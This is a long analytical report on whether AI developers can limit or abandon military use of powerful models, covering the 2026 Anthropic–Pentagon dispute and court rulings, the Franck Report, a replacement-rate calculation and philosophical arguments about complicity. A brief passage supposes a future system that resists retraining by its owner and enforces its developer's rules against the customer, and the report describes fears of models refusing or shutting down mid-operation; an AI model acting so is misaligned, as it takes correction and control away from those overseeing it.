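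On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and other Anthropic staff. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the government, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president require companies to put government orders first.

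The two threats were inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Hegseth carried out only the first, so no court has decided whether the 1950 law permits the second. A government could plausibly use such a law to obtain a finished model. It would have more trouble forcing researchers to invent the next one, because people who object can resign or do poor work. But a state that already has a very capable model may not need its inventors for some time.

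Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Michael nevertheless emailed Amodei on 4 March that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft contract.

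### Claude stayed in use

The designation did not stop the military from using Claude. The Pentagon had used it in connection with various military operations since 2024, according to the April order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts that war with Iran began within days of the break and that the government went on using Claude Gov. The National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* says employees and contractors were reportedly still using Claude in April. Anthropic also offered its new Mythos model to government agencies for defending networks.

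The continued use shows that a refusal has little effect on a model the customer already has. But Anthropic had never asked the military to stop using Claude altogether, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon make an orderly move to another supplier. Lin's account of the undisputed facts contains no example of the Pentagon using Claude for either prohibited purpose, though Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might not have known of one.

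Even asking about military use could count against a developer. During one operation, an Anthropic executive, unnamed in the court papers, asked a software vendor about the use of Claude. Michael later cited this as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. A developer that cannot see how its system is used on a classified network depends on such conversations to learn whether its customer is keeping to the contract, and it may now be less willing to start them.

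### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument was that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, and not, as Hegseth wrote, "unelected tech executives". Voters cannot remove the head of a software company as they can a president or the members of Congress who fund a war. The manufacturer of a fighter aircraft is not expected to choose which wars it may fly in. Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves the Constitution, surveillance laws and the laws of war in place. On this view, Congress should change those laws if they are out of date, because a contract lets an official and a company settle privately what the country should decide in public.

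Michael also said that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of the prohibitions. Commanders under attack may not have time to call, and the company might refuse. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But even a policy that stays fixed during a battle could cause trouble if its wording is vague. Officers would have to judge whether a defensive system that fires by itself at incoming drones counts as an autonomous weapon.

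The government's lawyers also argued that the military could not fully trust Anthropic's models. AI models are opaque, so a customer cannot inspect one and be sure what it will refuse, and Anthropic could in principle build a new limit into the next version without telling anyone. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer Sharon Swingle told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". The court took the danger seriously, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make important operations fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

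These arguments are strongest against a company that keeps control of a weapon in the field. A developer able to switch off a country's defences would have a power that nobody had voted to give it, and might use that power for its own ends. This is a good reason for a democracy to refuse such an arrangement, but a less convincing objection to a limit that the supplier announces before the sale. Amodei agreed publicly that the Pentagon makes military decisions. The Pentagon could have declined Anthropic's terms and bought another model, and Congress could have passed a law. An elected government has a right to choose its methods, but that does not obviously entitle it to every private person's help.

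Relying on the law to set the limits also has a weakness, because in practice the executive's own lawyers first decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not review the question for years, if at all. A company that agrees to "all lawful uses" therefore accepts those lawyers' judgement. People who trust the government may find that reasonable, but it provides no protection if those who command the armed forces misuse the system, which is the case that matters most to the argument for abandonment.

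The democratic objection is stronger when the government has no alternative supplier. If five companies sell similar models, a refusal by one is an ordinary business decision. But when one company has the only superintelligence, its refusal could determine whether the country can defend itself, and it is much harder to argue that the company is only declining a contract.

### The two rulings

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under each law go to a different court. The outcomes differed largely because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

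Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She applied 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She read the statute as aimed at hidden attacks, such as a foreign agent's malicious code. She found that it did not cover a company that openly argues about contract terms, and that the government had no specific reason to expect sabotage. Michael's four-page memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a battle, but undisputed evidence showed that it could not. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered.

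Lin went further and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and the Fifth by giving the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. She set aside the designation and the wider bans. But MeriTalk points out that her ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to another supplier. The ruling also did not give Anthropic any right to have its limits respected by a government that already had the model.

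The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The case concerned 41 U.S.C. 4713, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should imply bad intent, like the words around it. The majority disagreed, holding that Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought the definition depended on what Anthropic does and not on why.

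Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the surrounding words limited "manipulate" to subversive or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction it dislikes, even if the restriction is lawful and applied in good faith. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off customers who do not pay. Under the majority's reading, that ability alone might make the service a risk.

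The two rulings are compatible in how they interpret the laws, but they conflict over why the government acted. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law she applied requires a hostile motive and the one before the majority does not. Both courts had to explain why the Pentagon kept negotiating after Anthropic publicly criticised it. The majority took this as a sign that the dispute was about the contract, since officials had put up with years of the company's advocacy. Lin thought officials might well have made a deal quietly after humiliating Anthropic in public, which made the punishment look more like retaliation.

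The legal commentary *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, March 2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically the same as punishing it for speaking. It adds that Trump and Hegseth came close to admitting that speech was part of the motive when they referred to a "WOKE COMPANY" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". A developer that refused without explaining why might therefore have a weaker constitutional claim than one that announced its reasons, though the announcement might also provoke the punishment.

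The D.C. Circuit's decision creates a dilemma for developers who want to limit military use of their models. Contractual limits are hard to enforce on a classified network, while limits trained into the model still apply there but may now give the Pentagon grounds for removing the product. The majority relied on Anthropic's training of the model even though the government had, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes, dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Under the decision, Anthropic can keep its limits, but the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. The rest of the federal government can still buy Claude.

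On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Full rehearings are rare, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin over retaliation give Anthropic a better chance than most petitioners have.

### What other suppliers agreed to

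Hegseth had reason to expect he could replace Anthropic. On 9 January he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI, Google and xAI already held Pentagon contracts as large as Anthropic's. OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI's stated ban on mass domestic surveillance sounds close to one of the two limits for which the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic. The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's wording easier to accept or more open to interpretation, or officials may by then have been punishing Anthropic for its manner. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the government's business, so his opinion is weak evidence. But he was right to ask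 who would notice a violation and what they could do about it. A promise not to spy on the population offers little protection if the supplier cannot see the prompts and so cannot detect violations.

Michael said that by June the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move away from Anthropic, and that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were replacing Claude on classified networks with minimal disruption. MeriTalk reported a deadline of 29 September for removing the rest. Michael had an interest in making the change sound easy, and the appeals court accepted that checking Claude's uses system by system would have been slow and expensive. Even so, the military depended on Claude in February and had mostly replaced it within months. The Pentagon also replaced Google after the company left Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage, in 2018.

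Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, even though their employers had signed contracts with the Pentagon. If enough suppliers refused the same uses, the Pentagon could not buy systems for those uses elsewhere, and Anthropic's limits would start to function as an industry standard. Too few suppliers did so in February and March 2026, and the designation showed the other companies what might happen to them if they refused.

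### The Franck Report

In June 1945, seven scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, part of the Manhattan Project, asked the American government not to drop the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. The first nuclear test was five weeks away, but the factories producing the explosive material were running, and the army had already received most of what it needed from Chicago.

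The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. Its argument was mainly political. The United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, so its safety would depend on an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. A surprise attack would make other countries less willing to trust the United States and would start an arms race.

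Franck had joined the project on condition that he could one day give senior officials his views on the bomb's use. He took the report to Washington, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was away and may never have read it. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, wrote in an attached note that the report left out the lives the bomb might save. On 16 June Compton and three other scientific advisers, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, told the government that they could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

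The advisers' remark about competence resembles Hegseth's complaint about tech executives, and it is partly fair, since Franck's group knew much less about the Japanese cabinet than about nuclear physics. But the group was right that the American monopoly would be short, as the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Developers may likewise know things about their systems that generals do not, such as how often a model misidentifies a target. That knowledge entitles them to a hearing, which Franck's promise had barely secured for him.

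Franck's group of Chicago scientists had less power than Anthropic. The government owned the bomb and employed the scientists, who could only try to persuade it, whereas Anthropic owned its model and could refuse to sign a contract. But Anthropic was in much the same position as the scientists once it had delivered copies of Claude, because the Pentagon could keep running them without its consent, just as the army could use a nearly finished bomb without the scientists' consent. An objection in 1942 or 1943 might also have failed, because the army could have recruited other physicists, but it would have delayed the project.

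### From Claude to a superintelligence

A developer can decline a military contract and survive. Anthropic told the court that the full set of bans could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the designation. Yet by September its reported valuation had passed $900 billion. This is encouraging for other developers, but Anthropic also had fast-growing civilian sales and, from late March, an injunction that blocked much of the punishment. A small company that depended on defence work might have had to give in.

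Anthropic could also keep its next model from the Pentagon, explain its reasons in public and refuse to build a version designed for uses it opposed. These options are worth having because they keep the developer from helping directly and may alert legislators and voters to a use that would otherwise have stayed secret. But Anthropic could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing either of the two disputed uses with someone else's system.

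The government would have more reason to insist on military use if the system were a superintelligence. Hegseth could blacklist Anthropic because he had other suppliers. If Claude had been the only system of its kind, he would have had a much stronger motive to use the Defense Production Act or take over the company's computers. Refusal is therefore safest for a developer when the government can buy elsewhere, but it also has the least effect then. Refusing could matter a great deal if nobody else had the system, though the state would be least likely to allow it.

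Training might give a developer more lasting influence over a superintelligence than over Claude. A more capable system might recognise a forbidden task even after a user had divided it into innocent-looking steps, and it might resist retraining. But a system that resists its legal owner is close to the loss of control that people fear, and it would enforce the developer's mistaken rules as firmly as the good ones. A government that has objected to a few of Claude's refusals would be unlikely to accept such a system from a private company if it had a choice.

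The second premise therefore holds fairly well when the customer is a determined home government. Anthropic's experience shows that limits depend on the customer's cooperation. They can still be useful, because officials who want to stay within a contract will often do so without anyone watching, but the argument for abandonment concerns a customer who may not cooperate. A developer has the most control before it hands over the weights, and the Defense Production Act threat suggests that even then, once the model exists, a government might not accept a refusal.

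## Whether someone else would build it anyway

A developer that cannot stop a determined government from misusing its system can still decline to build it. Whether declining would lower the expected harm, as the third premise holds, depends on who would build the system instead.

People who reply that others would build it anyway often treat three claims as one: that a rival would succeed, that it would succeed soon, and that its superintelligence would be more dangerous. One can be true while another is false. A rival might succeed only after fifteen years, giving governments that long to prepare. A rival that relies on copying or theft might succeed within months or not at all. The next company might sell to the same army on the same terms, making it no more dangerous than the one that stopped. The most dangerous rival, perhaps a dictator's security service, might not have enough chips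 to finish.

If superintelligence is possible, some rival would probably build it eventually. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 programmes working on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes were surely far too small to succeed, but Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will, in the long run, make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. There is some evidence for this in *Open-weight models*, a list of studies by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A 2025 study on the list found that models able to run on consumer hardware matched the best systems from a year earlier or less.

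Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive. The 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though many researchers now expect it sooner. This uncertainty weakens the reply less than it might seem to, because the replacement rate covers only the cases in which this project would have got there first. In those cases the methods work and the available chips are good enough, which would help rivals too.

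### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it used the index to compare closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and about 7 points, so open models had roughly kept pace without narrowing the gap.

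The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open model for cyber operations, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. This figure may be more useful for military purposes, since cyber operations need little manufacturing. GLM-5.3 could still do harm despite the lag. After the makers of the Firefox browser published security fixes, but before they sent them to users, the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

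American and Chinese companies both make closed and open models. Alibaba offers some of its strongest models only through its own servers, and OpenAI has released an open one. Still, many of the leading open models are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for a lead that disappears within months. A two per cent gap is consistent with a five-month lag, because a small difference in scores can take months to close.

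The lead among the American companies changes often. In Epoch AI's scores, first place passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice between November 2025 and March 2026. Several of the margins were about one point or less, well within the range of error, so the companies may have been level, much as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November 2026.

If one of these companies had stopped at any point in the past year, another American company would almost certainly have taken its place at the front within weeks or months. A Chinese developer would have come later, if at all. People who defend a project by saying that a rival would replace it tend to have Google or OpenAI in mind when they estimate how soon this would happen, but China when they describe the danger. Their argument works as intended only if the same rival would be both quick to replace the project and dangerous.

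### Why a follower might not get there alone

A four-month lag is how long a follower takes to match something a leader has already done. The leader's release proves that the result is possible, so the follower does not have to spend money finding out. Published papers, former employees and gossip reveal some of the method. The follower can also train its own model on the answers of the leader's model.

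These shortcuts may help explain why followers use so much less computing. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing as training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored within two points of it. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and some of the difference must come from ordinary improvements in method over those months. But nearly matching GPT-5 with a fraction of the computing doesn't show that a company could have produced GPT-5 first.

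If the leader stopped, the follower would have no newer answers to train on and no proof that the next step was possible. The follower might need several years to take that step, or run out of money trying. The measured lag could therefore greatly understate the delay abandonment would cause. It may also understate the present gap, because developers can tune their models to do well on public tests.

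But this helps the case for abandonment only if the project that stops is well ahead of everyone else. When several leaders are close together, followers can copy the ones that remain. A company that closes also releases hundreds of researchers, many of whom would probably take what they know to a competitor. Stopping also hinders rivals more if it happens before the project announces a breakthrough, because the announcement gives them the most valuable piece of information, which is that the approach works.

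### What China is trying to do

The argument that someone else would build superintelligence anyway also assumes that rivals want to build it. American politicians and executives most often name China as the rival, but Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and find that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as though it were trying to beat the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

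Many of these actors have something to gain. Abiri quotes OpenAI telling the American government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has also used competition with China to argue against copyright rules it dislikes. Because the company wants lighter regulation, its claims about Beijing's intentions are weak evidence. Washington has not behaved consistently either. It has allowed Nvidia to ship its highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government convinced it was in a race for world dominance would hardly do.

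There is evidence on the other side. Rendall and colleagues themselves point to an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, describes officials and companies in both countries using the race as an argument against regulation, which does not fit well with the idea that the race is only an American story. He also cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argues that Beijing used its crackdown on internet companies to push them towards core technologies, including AI. This suggests that the government has large industrial ambitions, though not necessarily that it is aiming at superintelligence.

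A secret programme is hard to rule out, since most of this evidence concerns what China does in public. But Chinese companies still publish the weights of some of their best models, which would be strange if the government were seeking a monopoly. The finding that China is not racing seems sound on today's public evidence.

The finding weakens the reply less than its supporters might hope. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a state as racing only if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the wish to reach AGI first. Under this definition, China could refrain from racing while Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai kept improving their models just to win customers. One of them might reach superintelligence some years after an American project would have. China could also decide to race later, partly in response to what American projects do.

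### What makes one project less controlled than another

Projects can differ in their limits on use, their security and their safety work, but military misuse depends most on who can order the system into use and who can stop them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all supplied the Pentagon, and a determined government can get around a supplier's limits. If Google replaced Anthropic as the leading developer, the same president would command the armed forces that used its system. So the danger of misuse by the US government may differ much less between two American companies than their published policies suggest.

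The difference between an American and a Chinese project could be larger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say the moral case for it rests on the belief that liberal democracies are substantially less likely to use world-dominating power for evil ends. Courts, elections and a free press are good reasons for this belief, since they give people more chances to stop an abuse. But the comparison has to be between the particular governments that would hold the system, at a time when the system may be weakening those checks. It also depends on who is at risk, since a resident of Taipei and a resident of Tehran might rank the two governments differently.

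A developer that publishes its weights gives up all control over their use, whatever its intentions. By that measure, Moonshot has less control over how its models are used than OpenAI does. But an open superintelligence, much like a stolen one, would make world domination less likely and local wars and repression more likely.

Security against theft is easier to compare in principle, because there is a five-level scale for it. In announcing its new safety policy, Anthropic (2026) quotes the research organisation RAND's judgement that the top level, SL5, is "currently not possible". If no company can keep out the best foreign intelligence services, differences in security between companies matter mainly against less capable thieves.

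Most of the remaining evidence comes from the developers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies have published safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. But they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports, so it is "grading its own homework". Outside review was compulsory only under narrow conditions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. This is an improvement, but Anthropic still proposes the reviewers.

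These frameworks also mostly address dangers other than military misuse. Anthropic's covers people who seek help with chemical or biological weapons and AI systems that sabotage their developers' work. The February 2026 version dropped radiological and nuclear risks, as well as its references to cyber operations. A reader of all twelve frameworks would learn little about what a defence ministry would do with any of the systems.

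Each developer therefore decides for itself whether its project is justified, and has an obvious interest in the answer. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. That view also gives their companies a reason to continue. If three developers each believe they are the most careful, at least two of them are wrong. A leader who concludes that every plausible successor would be more dangerous should ask whether an outsider with the same facts would agree.

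### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows how a developer argues, in its own defense, that someone else would build the technology anyway. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was built on conditional promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company would have to strengthen the filters on the model's answers and protect the model better against theft. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment.

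The pledge was never absolute. According to Williams and Freund, the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went much further, letting the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was binding.

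On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a third version without the pledge. It did not mention the Pentagon in its reasons. It described a collective action problem, in which the risk depends on what all developers do, not just one. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer carry out safety research.

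Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. It had expected clear danger signs that would persuade governments and competitors to act together, but the signs were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. American politics had also turned against regulation, and some planned safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

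The collective action argument includes all three claims: others would continue, they would set the pace, and their protections would be weaker. Anthropic named no particular rival and gave no estimate of how much less safe the world would become. It also admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, though it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for. The statement is therefore weak evidence about rivals. It also concerns a pause rather than abandonment, and catastrophic risks in general more than military misuse.

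The argument about safety research is stronger. A company with a leading model can study dangers that appear only in such models and offer its solutions to others. If it left, the remaining projects might become more dangerous than they are now, an effect that a simple comparison between the company and its rivals leaves out. But this argument holds only if the research is useful and rivals adopt it, and better control of AI does not stop a general from giving a harmful order.

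Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to think it better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have honoured. They agree that the collective action problem is real, and say that a company that believes this should press harder for regulation. Mowshowitz, however, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. The episode is a reason to discount any developer's claim to be safer than its rivals when that claim rests on promises about its future conduct.

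### Working out the replacement rate

Nobody has reliable numbers for any of this. The following illustration is original to this report. Its figures are invented, and it shows only how the three claims fit together.

The simple sum for the case for abandonment assumed that the project would certainly get there first. Suppose instead that it has a chance *P* of finishing first. Let *Q1* be the chance that a rival finishes first if the project continues, and *Q0* the chance that a rival does so if the project stops. When the project stops, it gives up a chance of *P*, and its rivals gain *Q0* − *Q1*. The replacement rate is the share of the lost chance that passes to them:

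*r* = (*Q0* − *Q1*) / *P*.

Suppose that if the project continues, it has a 0.30 chance of finishing first (*P*) and a rival has a 0.60 chance (*Q1*), which leaves a 0.10 chance that nobody succeeds. Suppose also that the risk of grave misuse is 0.10 if this project finishes first and 0.25 if a rival does. If the project continues, the total risk is 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.18. If it stops, the total risk is *Q0* × 0.25, where *Q0* is the chance that a rival then succeeds. Whether stopping lowers the risk therefore depends on how much it raises the rivals' chance of success.

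| | Chance this project finishes first | Chance a rival finishes first | Replacement rate | Risk of grave misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project continues | 0.30 | 0.60 | – | 0.18 |
| It stops and rivals mostly replace it | 0 | 0.87 | 0.9 | 0.2175 |
| It stops and rivals mostly do not | 0 | 0.69 | 0.3 | 0.1725 |

Continuing is safer at the higher replacement rate and stopping is safer at the lower one, although the rivals are equally dangerous in both cases. As in the simpler calculation, if the harms are equal in size, stopping lowers the risk whenever the project's own misuse risk is greater than the replacement rate, *r*, times the rival's. Here the two choices are equally risky when *r* is 0.4.

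In this example, 0.15 of the total risk of 0.18 comes from rivals that would win even if the project continued. Stopping would lower the total to 0.15 if nobody replaced the project, and raise it to 0.225 if rivals replaced it completely. A company with a modest chance of finishing first should therefore not expect its withdrawal to change the risk greatly in either direction. The decision matters much more for a project that is far ahead.

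The risk of stopping also depends on which rivals gain. At a replacement rate of 0.9, stopping and continuing carry equal risk if the projects that gain the abandoned project's chance of winning have a misuse risk of about 0.11, since 0.9 × 0.11 is roughly 0.10. A much more dangerous rival affects this comparison only if the withdrawal improves its chance of winning. If Anthropic's chance passed mainly to OpenAI and Google, the comparison should use their misuse risk rather than Beijing's.

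The evidence suggests that if a leading American company stopped in late 2026, another developer would probably build superintelligence anyway, and that the danger would be only slightly different. If so, stopping alone would barely raise or lower the risk of military misuse. The argument that someone else would build it anyway is much stronger for a project whose only close competitor is an aggressive dictatorship, and much weaker for one so far ahead that its competitors need to learn from its work to make progress.

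### What a delay is worth

The calculation considers whether a rival finishes first, but not when. Even a rival certain to succeed would need some time, and governments may be better prepared for a superintelligence that comes later. In the meantime, legislatures could restrict domestic surveillance, network owners could repair weaknesses, and rival states could negotiate limits. A delay could also outlast a particular leader, which might be its greatest benefit if that leader was the likely source of the misuse.

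Stopping delays superintelligence only if this project would have come first. In the example with a replacement rate of 0.9, stopping becomes the safer choice only if the delay cuts the replacements' misuse risk from 0.25 to below about 0.11. Four months would probably be too short, since few legislatures can pass a serious law that quickly, let alone ratify a treaty. Five or ten years might be enough if people used them well. The value of the delay therefore depends heavily on whether the followers can finish without a leader to copy.

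Delay also has drawbacks. If superintelligence would cure diseases, some people will die waiting for it. A hostile state that is now two years behind might catch up during the delay, and the eventual winner might then be worse than the one that would have taken over without it.

Some people who favor continuing think a leader can create a more useful delay by staying ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead leaves "room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it for safety work when the danger is greatest. They object that he assumed the government would care about safety, when the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. The size of the lead also limits the delay. A company four months ahead can spend at most four months on extra caution before it loses its lead, and American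 companies have often led one another by less than that.

The leader must also be willing to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay of its next large training run shows that a company can do so briefly without losing its place. But since February 2026, such pauses have been at the company's discretion. In an April revision of the policy, Anthropic (2026) made clear that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this freedom does not commit it to pausing.

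## Whether being replaceable excuses taking part

If a rival would build the same system just as soon and with the same results, stopping would prevent no harm. Many people conclude that continuing is permissible, though few accept this reasoning in other cases. A shop robber, for example, cannot excuse himself by proving that a second robber was waiting outside. Philosophers have debated this excuse for half a century, often using weapons research as their example.

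### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, describes George, a young chemist who cannot find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue regardless, and that if George refuses, the job will certainly go to another chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research faster. He is making the offer partly because this other man's zeal alarms him.

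If George refuses the job, someone more dangerous will certainly take it. Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, George should therefore accept. His family would gain, and the weapons research would go more slowly than it would under his replacement.

Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and he also objects to how utilitarians reach it. They judge an act only by its consequences, so they hold George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams calls this "negative responsibility". It leaves out the idea that each person is "specially responsible for what he does". If George refuses, the other chemist can take the job, but that chemist will still have chosen to develop the weapons himself.

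Utilitarianism also has trouble accounting for integrity, by which Williams means the connection between people's actions and the convictions they have built their lives around. If George must drop his opposition to chemical weapons whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences, their projects decide what he does. A utilitarian might call him squeamish. Williams replies that George's revulsion expresses a judgement that the work is wrong, and treating it as just an unpleasant feeling doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken.

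Integrity is not always decisive, however. In a second story, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, though he denies that this is obvious. He suggests it may matter that the people at risk, who are begging Jim to accept, are real and present.

A developer that claims it must build superintelligence to save the world from someone worse is presenting itself as Bernard Williams's Jim, who can save nineteen captives by shooting one and whom the captives beg to do it. It looks more like Williams's George, a chemist urged to take a weapons research job because a more zealous chemist would otherwise get it. The developer is only predicting that its rival will do harm, the victims are mostly hypothetical, and nobody has asked them what they want.

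### When one person's act makes a difference

Jonathan Glover's *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of his 1975 essay, also discusses a scientist who would work on chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise do it. The excuse seems to justify far too much, since there is always somebody willing to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber. But Glover thinks anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

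Glover first separates the excuse that someone else would do it anyway from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Some outcomes have an absolute threshold, as in an election, where one more vote changes nothing unless it makes or breaks a tie. Other harms build up gradually, and each contribution adds to the harm but is too small to notice. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so when they return a week later, each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides that he has harmed nobody, but all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it.

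His principle matters for large AI projects. If a thousand engineers together bring a dangerous system forward by a year, each brings it forward by less than nine hours on average, which sounds harmless. But if the system's earlier arrival causes a million deaths, each engineer's share is a thousand. The principle does not rebut the excuse about replacement, though, because if somebody else would have done the same work, the engineer seems to have added nothing.

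Asking "What if everyone did that?" does not help much either. Glover draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question must describe the act fully. The scientist should therefore ask what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is that nothing would change. Relying on a vaguer question can also lead to terrible decisions. For example, a state that disarms because the world would be better if every state did so may be destroyed if it disarms alone.

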